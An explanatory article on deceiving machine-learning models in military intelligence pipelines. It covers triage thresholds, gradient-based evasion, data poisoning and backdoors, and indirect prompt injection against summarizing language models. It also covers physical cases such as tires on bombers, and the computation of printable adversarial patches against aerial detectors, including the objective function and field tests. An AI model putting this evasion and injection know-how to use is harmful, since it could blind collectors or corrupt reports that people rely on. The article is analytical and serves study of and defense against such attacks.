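# Deceiving automated intelligence analysis

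## How machines sort and summarize collected intelligence

Automated intelligence analysis is the use of machine-learning models (programs that learn a task from examples) to sort, label, translate and summarize what a military or intelligence service collects. Deceiving it means arranging the collected material so that the models produce a wrong result. Armies have long hidden tanks under nets and sent false radio traffic to fool human observers. Today a program often processes a photograph or recording before any person does, so deception can target the program. The collector is the side that gathers the material and runs the models, and the deceiver is the side that wants the analysis to be wrong. The pipeline is the chain of automated steps that carries material from a sensor or source to a report.

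Intelligence collectors automate because they record more than their staff can review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite-imaging company, told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's imagery, according to the CSIS explainer *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Defense officials say that the Maven Smart System, the US military's main platform for automating this work, processes about 6 million pages a day, according to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. At two minutes a page, reading them all would take 25,000 people a full working day.

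### One day's collection

Suppose a collector watches a foreign naval port for a day. A satellite and a drone photograph the quays. Receivers record radar pulses and radio traffic. Other equipment records telephone calls in a language that few of the collector's staff speak, and software copies local news sites and public social-media posts. Different programs handle different parts of this material. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, describe models that recognize objects in sensor feeds and others that analyze signals, calls and broadcasts, and note that vendors advertise language models for drafting reports and briefings.

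Software first filters the collected material. It discards duplicates, photographs of solid cloud and recordings that contain no speech, then drops or ranks lower any material that looks irrelevant, such as advertising. Filters have to use little computing power per item because they run on everything, so they are usually crude.

Images then go to models that identify objects of interest. A classifier assigns an input to a category ("frigate", "fishing boat", "neither"). A detector also marks where the object is in the image. According to CSIS, Maven shows the marked object on the operator's screen inside a yellow box. Similar models sort radio pulses by the type of transmitter that probably sent them.

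Telephone calls go through more steps. A speech model turns sound into text by choosing the likeliest words, so a syllable lost in noise can still come out as a confident-looking word. A translation model turns that text into the collector's language, and an extraction model marks the names of people, places, ships and units. Linking software then decides which records belong together, such as whether the "Captain Orlov" in one call is the Orlov in a news story from last spring, and whether the ship mentioned in the call is the one in the yellow box. A wrong match can combine the records of two different people. Finally, a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to continue and answer text, summarizes the results of the earlier steps. Each step works from the output of the one before, so an early mistake can grow.

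A person usually first looks at imagery just after detection. CSIS reports that analysts remain responsible for reviewing and validating the labels that Maven's models attach. With speech and web text, a person's first look can come much later, after a call has been through filtering, transcription, translation, extraction and linking, and sometimes only once a summary exists. Wood and colleagues describe Palantir's MetaConstellation, where users set rules that trigger automatic notifications and ask the system questions in plain language. An analyst working this way starts from an alert or an answer, and goes back to the recording only if something seems wrong.

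Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, describe a military case in which software combines intercepted messages between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles and civilians' social-media posts, then gives the analyst a ranked list of targets with a confidence level for each. They object that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". CSIS is less concerned and holds that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigor. That may well be true of the boxes on the screen, which a trained person can check one at a time. It is harder to believe of the frames with no boxes, since an analyst who validates labels has little reason to open them. The machine's choice of what a person will see and what to set aside is called triage, and a deceiver with something to hide only has to get the machine to set it aside.

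### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Inside a classifier, the answer is a number before it is a word. To a computer an image is a long list of brightness values, x1, x2 and so on up to xn. The simplest classifier multiplies each value by a weight that it learned in training and adds everything up:

z = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn + b

Here b is a constant, also learned. A neural network, the kind of model behind most image recognition, stacks many such sums in layers with a simple non-linear function between them, and it also produces a raw score z for each category. In the two-category case, the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the raw score to a number between 0 and 1. A z of 0 gives 0.5, and a z of 2 gives about 0.88. People tend to read 0.88 as "88 percent likely", but that is justified only if someone has checked the scores against the truth on similar material. A model can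 give a wrong answer a score of 0.99 when an image is unlike anything in its training data.

Somebody then has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system flags an item. The system makes a false positive when it flags something it shouldn't, such as a fishing boat that it marks as a frigate. It makes a false negative when it fails to flag something it should, such as a real frigate.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and because the things worth finding are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can bury the real finds. In an invented example, a day's imagery consists of 100,000 tiles, 100 of which show a missile launcher. At a low threshold, the model catches 90 launchers and wrongly flags 2 percent of the empty tiles. Analysts get 2,088 flags, of which about 4 percent are real. A higher threshold cuts the false flags to one empty tile in a thousand,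 or about 100, but the model catches only 60 launchers. Analysts now get 160 flags, and more than a third are real. The system feels far better to them, but it misses 40 launchers instead of 10.

False negatives are also harder to notice than false positives, because nobody looks at them, whereas a person sees a false positive and discards it, perhaps complaining to the developers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks on such models published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an example from computer security. A commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake log-in pages that thieves use to steal passwords, passed the cases it scored as uncertain to security staff. Among 4,600 of those cases, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to get through. The 100 could not include altered pages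 that the detector scored as clearly harmless, because those never reached the staff.

### Gradients

To lower a score, an attacker has to know which parts of the input it depends on. The gradient provides this as a list of numbers, one for each input value. Each number gives the direction and strength of the change in the score if that value went up a little and all the others stayed the same.

Developers compute gradients constantly, because training runs on them. They hold the example fixed, work out how each weight affects the error, and shift the weights to reduce it. An attacker turns this around, holding the weights fixed and shifting the input. If g1, g2 and so on are the entries of the gradient and d1, d2 and so on are small changes to the pixels, then

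change in z ≈ g1·d1 + g2·d2 + … + gn·dn

Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, brightness runs from 0 to 1, and every entry of the gradient is either +0.04 or −0.04. If each pixel changes by 0.01 in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel, and the raw score typically moves by about 0.04. If the sign of the gradient is instead used to choose the direction that lowers the score for each pixel, the same size of change lowers the score by 10,000 × 0.04 × 0.01 = 4. A raw score of 2 drops to −2, and the model's output falls from 0.88 to 0.12. A person comparing the two pictures would probably see no difference.

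A classifier can therefore tolerate a lot of random noise and still fail on a faint, calculated pattern. The arithmetic is only approximate for a real network because its gradient shifts as the input changes, so the stronger methods that Vassilev and colleagues describe take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each one. The arithmetic also suits images and sound better than text. Brightness and sound pressure can change by tiny amounts, but words can't, and an attacker who swaps one word for another also has to keep the meaning intact.

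Attackers do not always use mathematical methods. When the researchers examined the 100 altered phishing pages by hand, they found cropping, masking and blurring, but no sign that anyone had computed a gradient.

### The ways in

NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks partly by the attacker's goal, which may be to stop a system from working, extract private information from it, or make its outputs serve the attacker's purpose. NIST calls the last of these an integrity violation, and deceiving an intelligence pipeline is mostly an attack of this kind. The three main ways to attempt it differ in what the deceiver must have access to.

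Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model gives a wrong result, without altering the model itself. The deceiver needs to control only what the sensor records, which can be a physical object. In *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, a technical note from the US Army's engineering research center, Yu and Chopra changed the appearance of 1/35-scale plastic replicas of two Army vehicles, photographed them with a smartphone, and studied how the changes degraded a neural network's performance.

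Before a model is put to use, a deceiver can poison it by adding or changing examples in its training data, which makes the trained model itself wrong. Some poisoning creates a backdoor, a hidden response that appears only when a trigger the deceiver chose is present, so the model passes ordinary tests. Vassilev and colleagues point out that a backdoor attack requires the deceiver to influence the training data and later put the trigger into the collected material.

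Hidden instructions, which NIST lists as indirect prompt injection, cause a language model to treat text in a document as a command when its job was only to read the document. The attack works because the model receives the operator's request and the document together, as one run of text. The model learns in training to tell the two apart, but nothing enforces the distinction. A deceiver who can get a web page or an email into the collection can therefore reach the model. NIST places this attack under generative AI, the models that produce text or images, and covers evasion in a separate chapter on predictive models, which assign labels and scores. An intelligence pipeline contains both kinds of model, often one after the other.

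A deceiver's knowledge of the target matters as much as the method. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the target, including its design, weights and training data, and can compute its gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has none of this. NIST also has a gray-box category for cases in between, such as when the attacker knows a model's design but not its weights.

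In much of the research labeled black-box, the attacker can send inputs to the model and see its outputs. Vassilev and colleagues note that recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 such queries. These conditions are realistic for an attack on a commercial online service, but a foreign state cannot query a model on a classified network. Success rates from white-box experiments are therefore closer to a worst case for the collector than to a forecast, and even published black-box results may overstate how well deception would work.

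### How far the systems are in use in 2026

The United States publishes the most about its own adoption of these systems. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to military users, and the software company Palantir now builds the Maven Smart System that came out of it. The platform puts drone video, satellite images, signals intelligence and documents on one map. At US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024, CSIS reports. The system had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and more than 100,000 by September 2026, twice the January level, according to a senior Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). He tied the growth to the war with Iran.

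All US combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations around the world, had Maven licenses by early 2026 (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). A Pentagon memo of 9 March ordered that Maven become a formal program with its own budget line by the end of the fiscal year (DefenseScoop, *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, 2026). Maven is attractive because it can reduce the staff needed for targeting. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco compare 20 soldiers using Maven in 2022 with the 2,000 staff who did comparable work in Iraq in 2003.

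Language models arrived in Maven later than image detectors. According to CSIS, they answer analysts' questions in ordinary language and search thousands of detections from the image models for patterns over time. Anthropic's Claude still powered Maven's language functions when CSIS wrote its explainer, and news reports describe its use through Maven in the war with Iran. By then a contract dispute had led the Pentagon to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which obliges vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply models for classified networks. The model that writes Maven's summaries may therefore change from one year to the next.

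GenAI.mil, by contrast, is a general office assistant for the whole department. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini cleared for controlled unclassified information, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. Fortune (2026) reported 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million, and by late September a Pentagon official was claiming more than 2 million in a single week, according to Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. Very few of those people can be intelligence analysts, but routine reporting is moving to the same sort of tool. The Pentagon's GenAI Task Force built an agent, a language model that carries out a task in several steps, for the White House group that handled the soccer World Cup. The task force's lead said in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads,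 Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* that the agent cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Reports of that kind can end up as input to someone else's pipeline.

Other countries disclose less than the United States. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point to Ukraine's Delta system, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and Chinese experiments with similar tools. Officials in Washington and elsewhere mostly publish counts of users, pages, targets or minutes saved. These figures show that models now process a great deal of collected material before it reaches the people who act on it, but they don't include error rates, either for normal use or for cases where someone is trying to deceive the models.

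## What it means to deceive a pipeline rather than a person

Military planners have traditionally aimed deception at an enemy commander's mind. According to *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025), US doctrine normally treats the enemy's surveillance system as a channel that carries false information to the decision-maker. An army that sets out dummy tanks on this principle wants the enemy's aircraft to photograph them clearly.

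NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Operations Security and Deception* (2020) defines deception as deliberate measures that mislead a decision-maker into behaving to the commander's advantage, and a footnote allows the decision-maker to be "a person or artificial intelligence". The footnote is a little odd in a document that calls deception "a psychological process" and explains it through human habits of thought. But it fits triage well, because a model that sets an image aside has in effect decided for the collector that nobody will look at it.

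### What counts

Deceiving a pipeline means arranging material so that an automated step mishandles it, although a competent person examining the original would get it right. The material, which the collector gathers itself, might be a vehicle in front of a camera, a broadcast, a document, or a picture that later ends up in a model's training data.

Ordinary camouflage falls outside this definition because it works on any viewer. A tank under a net that blends into a hedge is as hard for an analyst to spot as for a detector. Jamming drowns a signal in noise, so the receiver records little of use and the collector can usually detect the noise, whereas a deceived pipeline keeps running and produces results that look normal.

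Breaking into the collector's network can also produce a false report, but an intruder changes files or scores after the sensors have recorded the truth. A deceiver doesn't need access to the network. The two methods can overlap, as in a cyberattack to poison an enemy's training data, which the Australian author Jacob Simpson proposed in The Forge in 2020. There, the break-in is only a way to deliver the poisoned data.

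### Hiding, flooding and misleading

A deceiver may try to hide an item, flood the pipeline, or mislead the collector. Hiding succeeds when the pipeline never shows the item to a person, flooding when the pipeline raises more false alerts than people can check, and misleading when the collector accepts a false item as real.

A hypothetical example shows the difference. A collector takes in a million images a day, and 100 of them show a missile launcher. Its detector catches 90 percent of the launchers and raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of the other images, which makes 90 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Analysts can check 1,500 alerts a day, so they review them all and see every launcher the detector caught.

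Now the deceiver changes the look of the launchers, and the detection rate drops to 30 percent. Analysts see 30 launchers. They finish the day's alerts with time to review another 470, but the extra time doesn't help them find the other 70 launchers, which are in images that nobody opens. The total number of alerts has fallen by only 60, a drop that a cloudy day could also cause.

Suppose instead that the deceiver leaves the launchers alone and puts out decoys that trigger 10,000 alerts. The detector still catches 90 launchers, but they are now among 11,090 alerts. If analysts check 1,500 alerts at random, about 13.5 percent of the total, they can expect to find 90 × 1,500 / 11,090, or about 12 launchers.

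| Situation | Alerts per day | Alerts checked | Launchers that people see |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deception | 1,090 | 1,090 | 90 |
| Hiding | 1,030 | 1,030 | 30 |
| Flooding | 11,090 | 1,500 | about 12 |
| Hiding and flooding | 11,030 | 1,500 | about 4 |

Unlike hiding, flooding has to pass a threshold before it works, because the first 410 decoy alerts only use up the analysts' spare time. Halving the number of launchers they see takes about 1,900 decoy alerts, and doing as much damage as hiding did takes about 3,400. The deceiver needs fewer decoys than alerts, since satellites and drones may photograph the same decoy many times, but software that groups alerts by location would undo much of that advantage.

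Assuming that analysts check alerts at random also favors one side or the other, because analysts can usually sort alerts by score. If the detector scores real launchers higher than decoys, analysts who start at the top of the list will find the launchers and the flood will fail. If it scores decoys higher, analysts may see no launchers, because checking 10,000 decoy alerts is more than six days' work.

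A decoy can waste an analyst's time by fooling only the detector, but to get into a report it must also get past whoever checks the alert, if anyone does. Of the 1,500 alerts that analysts check during the flood, about 1,350 are decoys. If the analysts correctly reject 99 of every 100 decoys, they still accept about 14, which is more than the number of real launchers they find. But any collector would notice a tenfold jump in alerts and become suspicious, whereas one good decoy on a quiet day would add a single alert to the usual 1,090.

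Misleading is easier where people work from summaries, because a checker who sees only the machine's output has little chance of catching its mistake.

Older theory divides deception differently. Ryan and Singer describe one type that increases ambiguity, so that the enemy cannot tell what is true, and another that reduces ambiguity by making a wrong answer attractive. Flooding resembles the first type, and misleading is the second. Hiding from a triage model fits neither very well, because the analyst has no question in mind to be confused about. It can still fit NATO's definition of deception, which counts inaction as a behavioral response.

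Simpson points out that a deceiver can hide an activity without changing how anything looks. He imagines an enemy whose warning software treats a sudden rise in Australian transport flights as a sign of attack. If Australian planners knew the threshold for a warning, they could keep the daily number of flights just below it. If the software kept learning from new data, they could raise the number gradually until it classed heavy traffic as normal.

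His larger aim is to make the enemy distrust its own system, and he suggests that one successful deception might do so permanently. That seems optimistic. The aim also conflicts with hiding, because a collector that stops trusting its triage may go back and open the images the model set aside.

### Tires on bombers

In the best-known case of apparent deception aimed at machines, Russian crews placed car or truck tires on bombers. A satellite photograph from August 2023 shows the tires on the wings and fuselage of a Tu-95 at Engels-2, a Russian air base that Ukrainian drones had attacked many times. Crews later did the same at Olenya, inside the Arctic Circle, where DroneXL (2024), citing The Barents Observer, reported up to 20 tires on each wing of Tu-95MS bombers.

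Observers disagreed about the tires' purpose. Some thought they might physically protect the aircraft from drones. An early article, The War Zone's *Russia really is using tires to protect its bombers from attack*, suggested that they might break up the aircraft's infrared outline and so confuse cruise missiles that match camera images against a stored picture. It also said nobody knew how well this worked.

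At a public event in September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying" an aircraft seen from above with tires on its wings, which she called a "classic unclassified example" (CSIS, *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, 2024). The same day, The War Zone (2024) presented her remark as the US military's confirmation that the tires were there to confuse missile seekers.

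Moore did not go that far in that passage, where she named no country and did not mention missiles. She was talking about models that sift through large amounts of imagery, and she complained that they change too slowly. If a developer updates a model only twice a year, she said, an adversary can put something else on the wings the day after the update and break the model again. She wanted the people who use the models to be able to label new examples and retrain them.

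The tires don't hide a bomber from people, since journalists identified the aircraft in commercial satellite photographs with the tires on. If the Russians meant to prevent recognition, they must have been trying to fool a machine, though which machine is less certain. The War Zone's stronger evidence is the timing, which points to missile seekers. Around when the tires appeared, Ukraine was starting to use a version of its Neptune missile reportedly fitted with an infrared imaging seeker, and it had already begun to receive Storm Shadow missiles, which use the same kind of guidance. A seeker steers a missile in its last moments, and no analyst reviews what it detects, so fooling one is not the same as fooling an intelligence pipeline. Moore's remark suggests that tires could also defeat a triage model, but she gave no measurements, and her remark is not evidence of Russian intent.

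Paint appears at Engels-2 as well. The War Zone describes outlines of Tu-95s on the tarmac beside the real ones, and a painted submarine with a false sail (the tower on top of the hull) at a naval base. These are attempts to mislead because they offer something false to find. The War Zone infers that they too are meant for imaging seekers. This is reasonable because a flat painted aircraft casts no shadow, and an analyst with a sharp photograph has a good chance of recognizing it as fake.

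### Decoys and false echoes

Both armies in Ukraine put out dummy weapons to draw fire, and The War Zone judged in 2024 that Ukraine had done more of it. An inflatable launcher can fool both a drone pilot and a detector because it has the correct shape from above. Its makers want to deceive whoever or whatever chooses where to shoot.

When a missile hits a dummy, the wreckage shows that the attacker made a mistake, but not at which step. A model may have labeled the dummy a launcher and an officer trusted the label, or an officer may have mistaken it for one in a video without a model's help. To tell which happened, investigators would need the attacker's records, or they would have to show the original images, without labels, to trained people and count how many made the same error.

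Software may even make the old kind of decoy less useful. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in August 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would be worthless because advanced algorithms would discount it immediately. He was arguing for decoys that imitate an aircraft's signature and its "pattern of life" (the movements and routines around it), rather than reporting a test.

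Some deceptions in the same war were clearly aimed at people. According to Ryan and Singer, before an attack near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, Ukrainian drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines that played recorded Ukrainian voices to make Russian soldiers think troops were there. The force that then took the trench consisted entirely of ground robots and drones.

False radar echoes are harder to classify. A radar sends out pulses and measures their echoes, and a small metal reflector of the right shape can return as strong an echo as a much larger vehicle. Software that labels the radar image will report a vehicle, and so may an experienced analyst. Neither has misread the image, because the false information is already in the measurement. This is therefore ordinary deception that happens to pass through a pipeline. The test is whether analysts can identify the object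 correctly from the raw radar image, without the software's label. Adversarial patterns, the markings that an attacker computes to make a model fail, are the opposite case, because people can often still recognize the object.

### Predictions of a contest between machines

In *Military Deception*, RAND Corporation researchers Geist and Blumenthal (2019) expected AI to help hiders more than searchers. They reasoned that the hider knows its own forces and can build an accurate model of how they look to sensors, while the searcher has to learn from incomplete data, some of which may be fake.

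Geist and Blumenthal then ask how a machine could use that advantage. In a generative adversarial network, one model produces fakes while another is trained to detect them, and each improves against the other. Developers have used the technique to make convincing photographs of people who don't exist, and Geist and Blumenthal think a military could use it to fake the sensor signatures of weapons. They are more interested in a picture from a similar system that looks like a furnished room at first glance but contains no recognizable object and makes no sense to people or machines. They suggest that an army could create the same effect on a battlefield with decoys, fake radio traffic and a careful arrangement of real equipment, planned by software they call "fog of war machines".

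This kind of ambiguity goes further than flooding, which takes up the time people have for checking. An analyst who examined the item closely would still not know what it was. They argue that deepfake detectors would not help much either, because a detector has to learn from real examples, and the hider can keep those scarce by mixing fakes into its genuine signals.

Meaningless data has a weakness as a deception, because it can itself be a warning. A collector who suddenly can't interpret one valley learns that someone is probably hiding something there, unless the hider has the resources to confuse the whole front. Geist and Blumenthal admit that deception has always competed with combat for resources, and that a deception the enemy sees through is worse than useless. In 2019 they described such a planner as a possibility and did not claim that anyone had built one.

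### Chinese counter-AI

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) uses the term "counter-AI warfare" for targeting enemy AI, according to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (November 2025). PLA Daily, the military's newspaper, wrote in May 2025 that the term covers attacks on data, algorithms and computing power, preferably all at once.

Attacks on data include feeding junk into the enemy's collection and giving a vehicle the radar, heat, visual and engine-vibration profile of a different one. Attacks on algorithms use inputs designed to exploit a model's weaknesses. Much of this would be deception of a pipeline, although a good enough imitation of another vehicle's heat and radar profile would fool human analysts too. Attacks on computing power mostly aren't deception. They range from missile strikes on data centers to electromagnetic noise that ties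 up the enemy's processors, which is closer to jamming.

Chinese companies sell equipment that suits these ideas. JX Gauss advertises full-size inflatable copies of radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts. Huaqin Technology offers camouflage against radar, infrared and visual sensors, and Chengdu M&S Electronics lists devices that generate false target signals. Defense One groups these as counter-AI products, but they also mislead sensors and people, so an army could have wanted nearly all of them before its enemy used models to sort images.

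Tencent Cloud and the security company Qi'anxin sell tools that monitor a language model's inputs and outputs, and RealAI's RealSafe automatically generates test cases designed to fool a model. The companies market these products as protection, but Defense One argues that they also improve China's offensive skills. That argument is more convincing for RealSafe than for the monitoring tools, because finding inputs that make a model fail is most of an attacker's work.

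The PLA has practiced some of this. In an exercise at Zhurihe, in the Gobi Desert, one side set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of units that weren't there. The other side, using sensors and AI-assisted targeting, fired at the fakes and gave away the positions of its own guns. It had lost more than half of its fire units by the time the controllers stopped the exercise. It is unclear from the account how much of the error came from the software and how much from the officers using it. In August 2023 an air force drone regiment added false targets to its training, but the purpose was to teach its own pilots to tell them from real ones.

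### Doctrine and observed use

Plans and articles greatly outnumber documented cases. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, warns that high-level Chinese plans are "poor indicators of AI development in practice". Procurement is somewhat better evidence because it involves spending money. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* describes PLA requests for technology to counteract US space-based systems and to generate and detect deepfakes. But a request doesn't show that a supplier delivered the technology or that a unit used it.

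Most of the public writing outside China consists of proposals. Simpson gave a personal view, not Australian policy. *淺談中共「兵棋推演變革」*, an article by 張 on Chinese wargaming in a Taiwanese navy journal, urges Taiwan to use polluted data and decoys against the PLA's decision software. *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence*, a 2025 opinion piece in C4ISRNET, calls on the United States to create a doctrine for attacking AI systems. Its proposed methods range from polluting language models to using radio-frequency weapons on AI hardware, but only the pollution would count as deceiving a pipeline.

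The deceptions observed in war are physical tricks using tires, painted aircraft, dummies and loudspeakers. Outsiders have worked out from photographs which of these were meant for machines, but none of the cases comes with records from inside a collector's pipeline showing that a model failed where a person would have succeeded. This is partly because much of the relevant material is classified, as Lievisse Adriaanse (2024) notes in *Hiring a Hackable Colleague*, a master's thesis on attacks against automated intelligence work. Successful hiding is also hard to study because the collector doesn't know it happened and the deceiver has every reason to keep quiet.

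## Patterns that fool imagery classifiers

Putting tires on a bomber relies on a guess about what will confuse a model. A deceiver who has a copy of the model can instead use its gradient to calculate which way to change each pixel. The example in the first section changed all 10,000 pixels of an image, but a deceiver can't alter the pixels inside a collector's camera. Researchers have therefore turned to adversarial patterns on printed sheets, decals and painted panels, which cover only a small part of the picture but can be as conspicuous as the calculation requires.

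### Computing a pattern

YOLOv3, a widely used detector that several of these experiments attack, draws many candidate boxes on an image and gives each one an objectness score, its confidence that the box contains an object. Software then discards the boxes below a threshold, often 0.5. A pattern hides a vehicle if it pushes every box on the vehicle below that threshold. A common way to compute one is to solve

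P* = arg min over P of { E[ s(A(x, P, t)) ] + a·N(P) + b·V(P) }

P is the pattern, stored as a grid of colored pixels. "Arg min over P" means the pattern that makes the expression in braces as small as possible, which is labeled P*. The symbol x stands for an overhead photograph of a vehicle, and t for a random draw of conditions, such as the pattern's size and angle and the brightness of the day. A(x, P, t) is the photograph after a program has pasted P into it under those conditions. The function s returns the detector's highest score for the vehicle, and E is the average of that score over many photographs and draws of t. Since the photograph does contain a vehicle, a lower score is a larger error, so P* is also the pattern with the largest expected error.

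The other two terms keep the pattern printable. N(P) sums each pixel's distance from the nearest printable color. If a pixel is pure green, (0, 1, 0), and the nearest printable color is (0.2, 0.7, 0.3), it contributes √(0.04 + 0.09 + 0.09), or about 0.47. V(P) sums the color differences between neighboring pixels, which favors smooth blotches over fine speckle that a printer or a distant camera would blur. The weights a and b set how much hiding power the designer will give up for these two properties.

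The program starts from random colors, measures the total, and uses its gradient to shift the pattern's pixels slightly. It repeats this thousands of times without changing the detector. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) also rotated the pattern by up to 20 degrees during this process, varied its brightness and contrast, and added simulated rain, fog and snow, so that the result would not depend on one set of conditions.

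A pattern that has to work in many conditions is much weaker than one made for a single picture. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) tested both kinds on 24 simulated overhead views. A separate pattern for each view made the model fail on all 24. A single pattern for every vehicle and view made it fail on 14, and on 10 when limited to what they could print.

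Shrestha and colleagues were stricter about color than most researchers, who penalize colors missing from a standard list. They printed a chart of 216 colors, scanned it, and allowed only the colors their own printer had reproduced. The printed colors were about 46 percent less saturated than the requested ones. Oddly, the restriction made the pattern more effective against three of the eleven models they tested. They checked whether the muted colors or the smaller number of inks explained this, and neither did.

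### RAND's Jeep

The best-known field test of such patterns for military purposes appears in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, RAND Corporation, 2022). In its scenario, an enemy hides a valuable vehicle from a collector whose staff can review only a small part of the surveillance and so look mainly at what the software has flagged.

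The team drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote property with dense foliage and open high desert. A professional drone photographer filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet, with and without printed patterns on the Jeep or on the ground along its route. The team ran the video through three detectors, each trained on a different collection of overhead images, and had white-box access to all three.

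In the digital test, the team pasted the patterns into images from the detectors' own training collections, and detection fell almost to zero. The printed patterns were much less effective. At about 100 feet they kept the detectors from drawing one box around the whole Jeep, and in some frames the detectors marked it as two objects. Above roughly 100 feet the patterns had no effect, because the camera could no longer resolve them.

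The detectors were not well suited to the job. None had a category for Jeeps, two had never trained on desert scenes, and one often labeled the Jeep a building even without a pattern. In most of the undisturbed frames, they still detected an object at the Jeep's location, so the comparison is informative, but the patterns might have affected a better-matched detector more or less.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research suggests. They estimated that a deceiver would need patterns at least the size of football fields at realistic surveillance distances, too large to use on anything that moves. They added that there are often cheaper and more practical ways to hide objects. The Russian tires seem to be an example. The team did not study patterns that create false targets.

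### One frame in a hundred

Zhang and colleagues also argued that a pattern would fail on a moving vehicle even if size were no obstacle. If it hid the vehicle in 99 percent of video frames, a detector processing 30 frames a second would still find the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. They considered this enough for tracking software to follow the vehicle. According to a note in the report, the estimate assumes that errors in different frames are uncorrelated.

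That assumption is doubtful, because two frames a thirtieth of a second apart show nearly the same angle, distance and light, so a pattern that fools the detector in one will probably fool it in the next. Over a long recording, the detector would still find the vehicle in 1 percent of frames, but those frames would be clustered. If each failure of the pattern lasted one second on average, a failure would start about once every 100 seconds.

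The table gives the chance that the detector never finds the vehicle, assuming that hidden and visible stretches vary randomly in length around their averages and that visible stretches last one second on average.

| Share of frames in which the pattern works | 10 seconds, independent frames | 10 seconds, clumped failures | 1 minute, clumped failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | 5 percent | 90 percent | 54 percent |
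| 90 percent | almost 0 | 30 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 70 percent | almost 0 | 1 percent | almost 0 |

The 3.3-second figure is therefore stated too confidently for a pattern that works 99 percent of the time. Such a pattern could easily get a vehicle through a short drone pass. But the argument quickly becomes stronger as the pattern's success rate falls. At 70 percent, clumping hardly helps the deceiver, and a printed pattern that works in 70 percent of frames from a useful height would already be remarkable.

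Even if the software finds the vehicle, it may not be able to track it. At 50 kilometers an hour, a car travels about 46 meters in 3.3 seconds, far enough for the software to confuse it with another car. A single flagged frame also looks much like a false alarm. A clump of 30 flagged frames would be stronger evidence but would occur less often.

None of this reasoning applies to a satellite that takes one photograph as it passes. A pattern that fools the classifier 99 percent of the time leaves the collector a 1 percent chance of a correct classification.

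### Printed patterns over real and model cars

Du and colleagues had already hidden real cars from cameras higher than RAND's limit. They filmed a street from a tenth-floor balcony, 40 meters up, and a car park from a drone at 60 meters (about 200 feet). They put a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 meters on a car's roof or laid printed strips on the ground around the car. In their example images, the scores of two cars with roof sheets fell from above 0.9 to 0.32 and 0.40, and the score of a car surrounded by strips fell from 0.91 to 0.29, all below the usual threshold.

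The 100-foot limit is therefore specific to RAND's camera, patterns and detectors. A pattern's effect depends on how many of the camera's pixels it fills, which depends on the lens as much as the height. But Du and colleagues had two advantages that a deceiver may lack. They knew the detector completely, and they computed each pattern from hundreds of photographs of the place where they would use it.

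Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, used this setup again to test how much of a pattern's digital effectiveness remains after printing. They measured the detector's average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when the detector finds the right objects and places its boxes accurately. The score was 56 without any pattern, 6 with a computed pattern on the roof, and 7.5 with strips around the car.

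However, sheets of random colors in the same positions cut average precision to 20 and 27, so well over half of the loss came from putting any busy sheet there. Woo and Lee attribute the loss mainly to the computed design. That fits their objectness scores, which the computed roof pattern lowered by 73 percent and the random one by only 29 percent, but it doesn't fit their average precision. They also advise against simulating bad weather while computing the pattern. Patterns computed with simulated weather lowered objectness less, but they lowered average precision slightly more.

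In the physical tests, cars on the street kept 20 to 34 percent of their normal score with roof sheets and 43 to 75 percent with strips. Cars in the car park kept 21 to 75 percent with roof sheets. At 75 percent, a car that normally scores 0.9 would still score about 0.67, and the detector would still flag it. Strips had worked better than roof sheets on the computer, and Woo and Lee suggest that they did worse outdoors because small errors in placement or viewpoint shift them relative to the car.

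These outdoor measurements may not be new. Woo and Lee's table of physical results cites the paper by Du and colleagues, and the two scenes, camera heights and sheet dimensions are the same in both papers. If Woo and Lee reused the earlier data, their 2026 paper adds digital comparisons but no second field trial.

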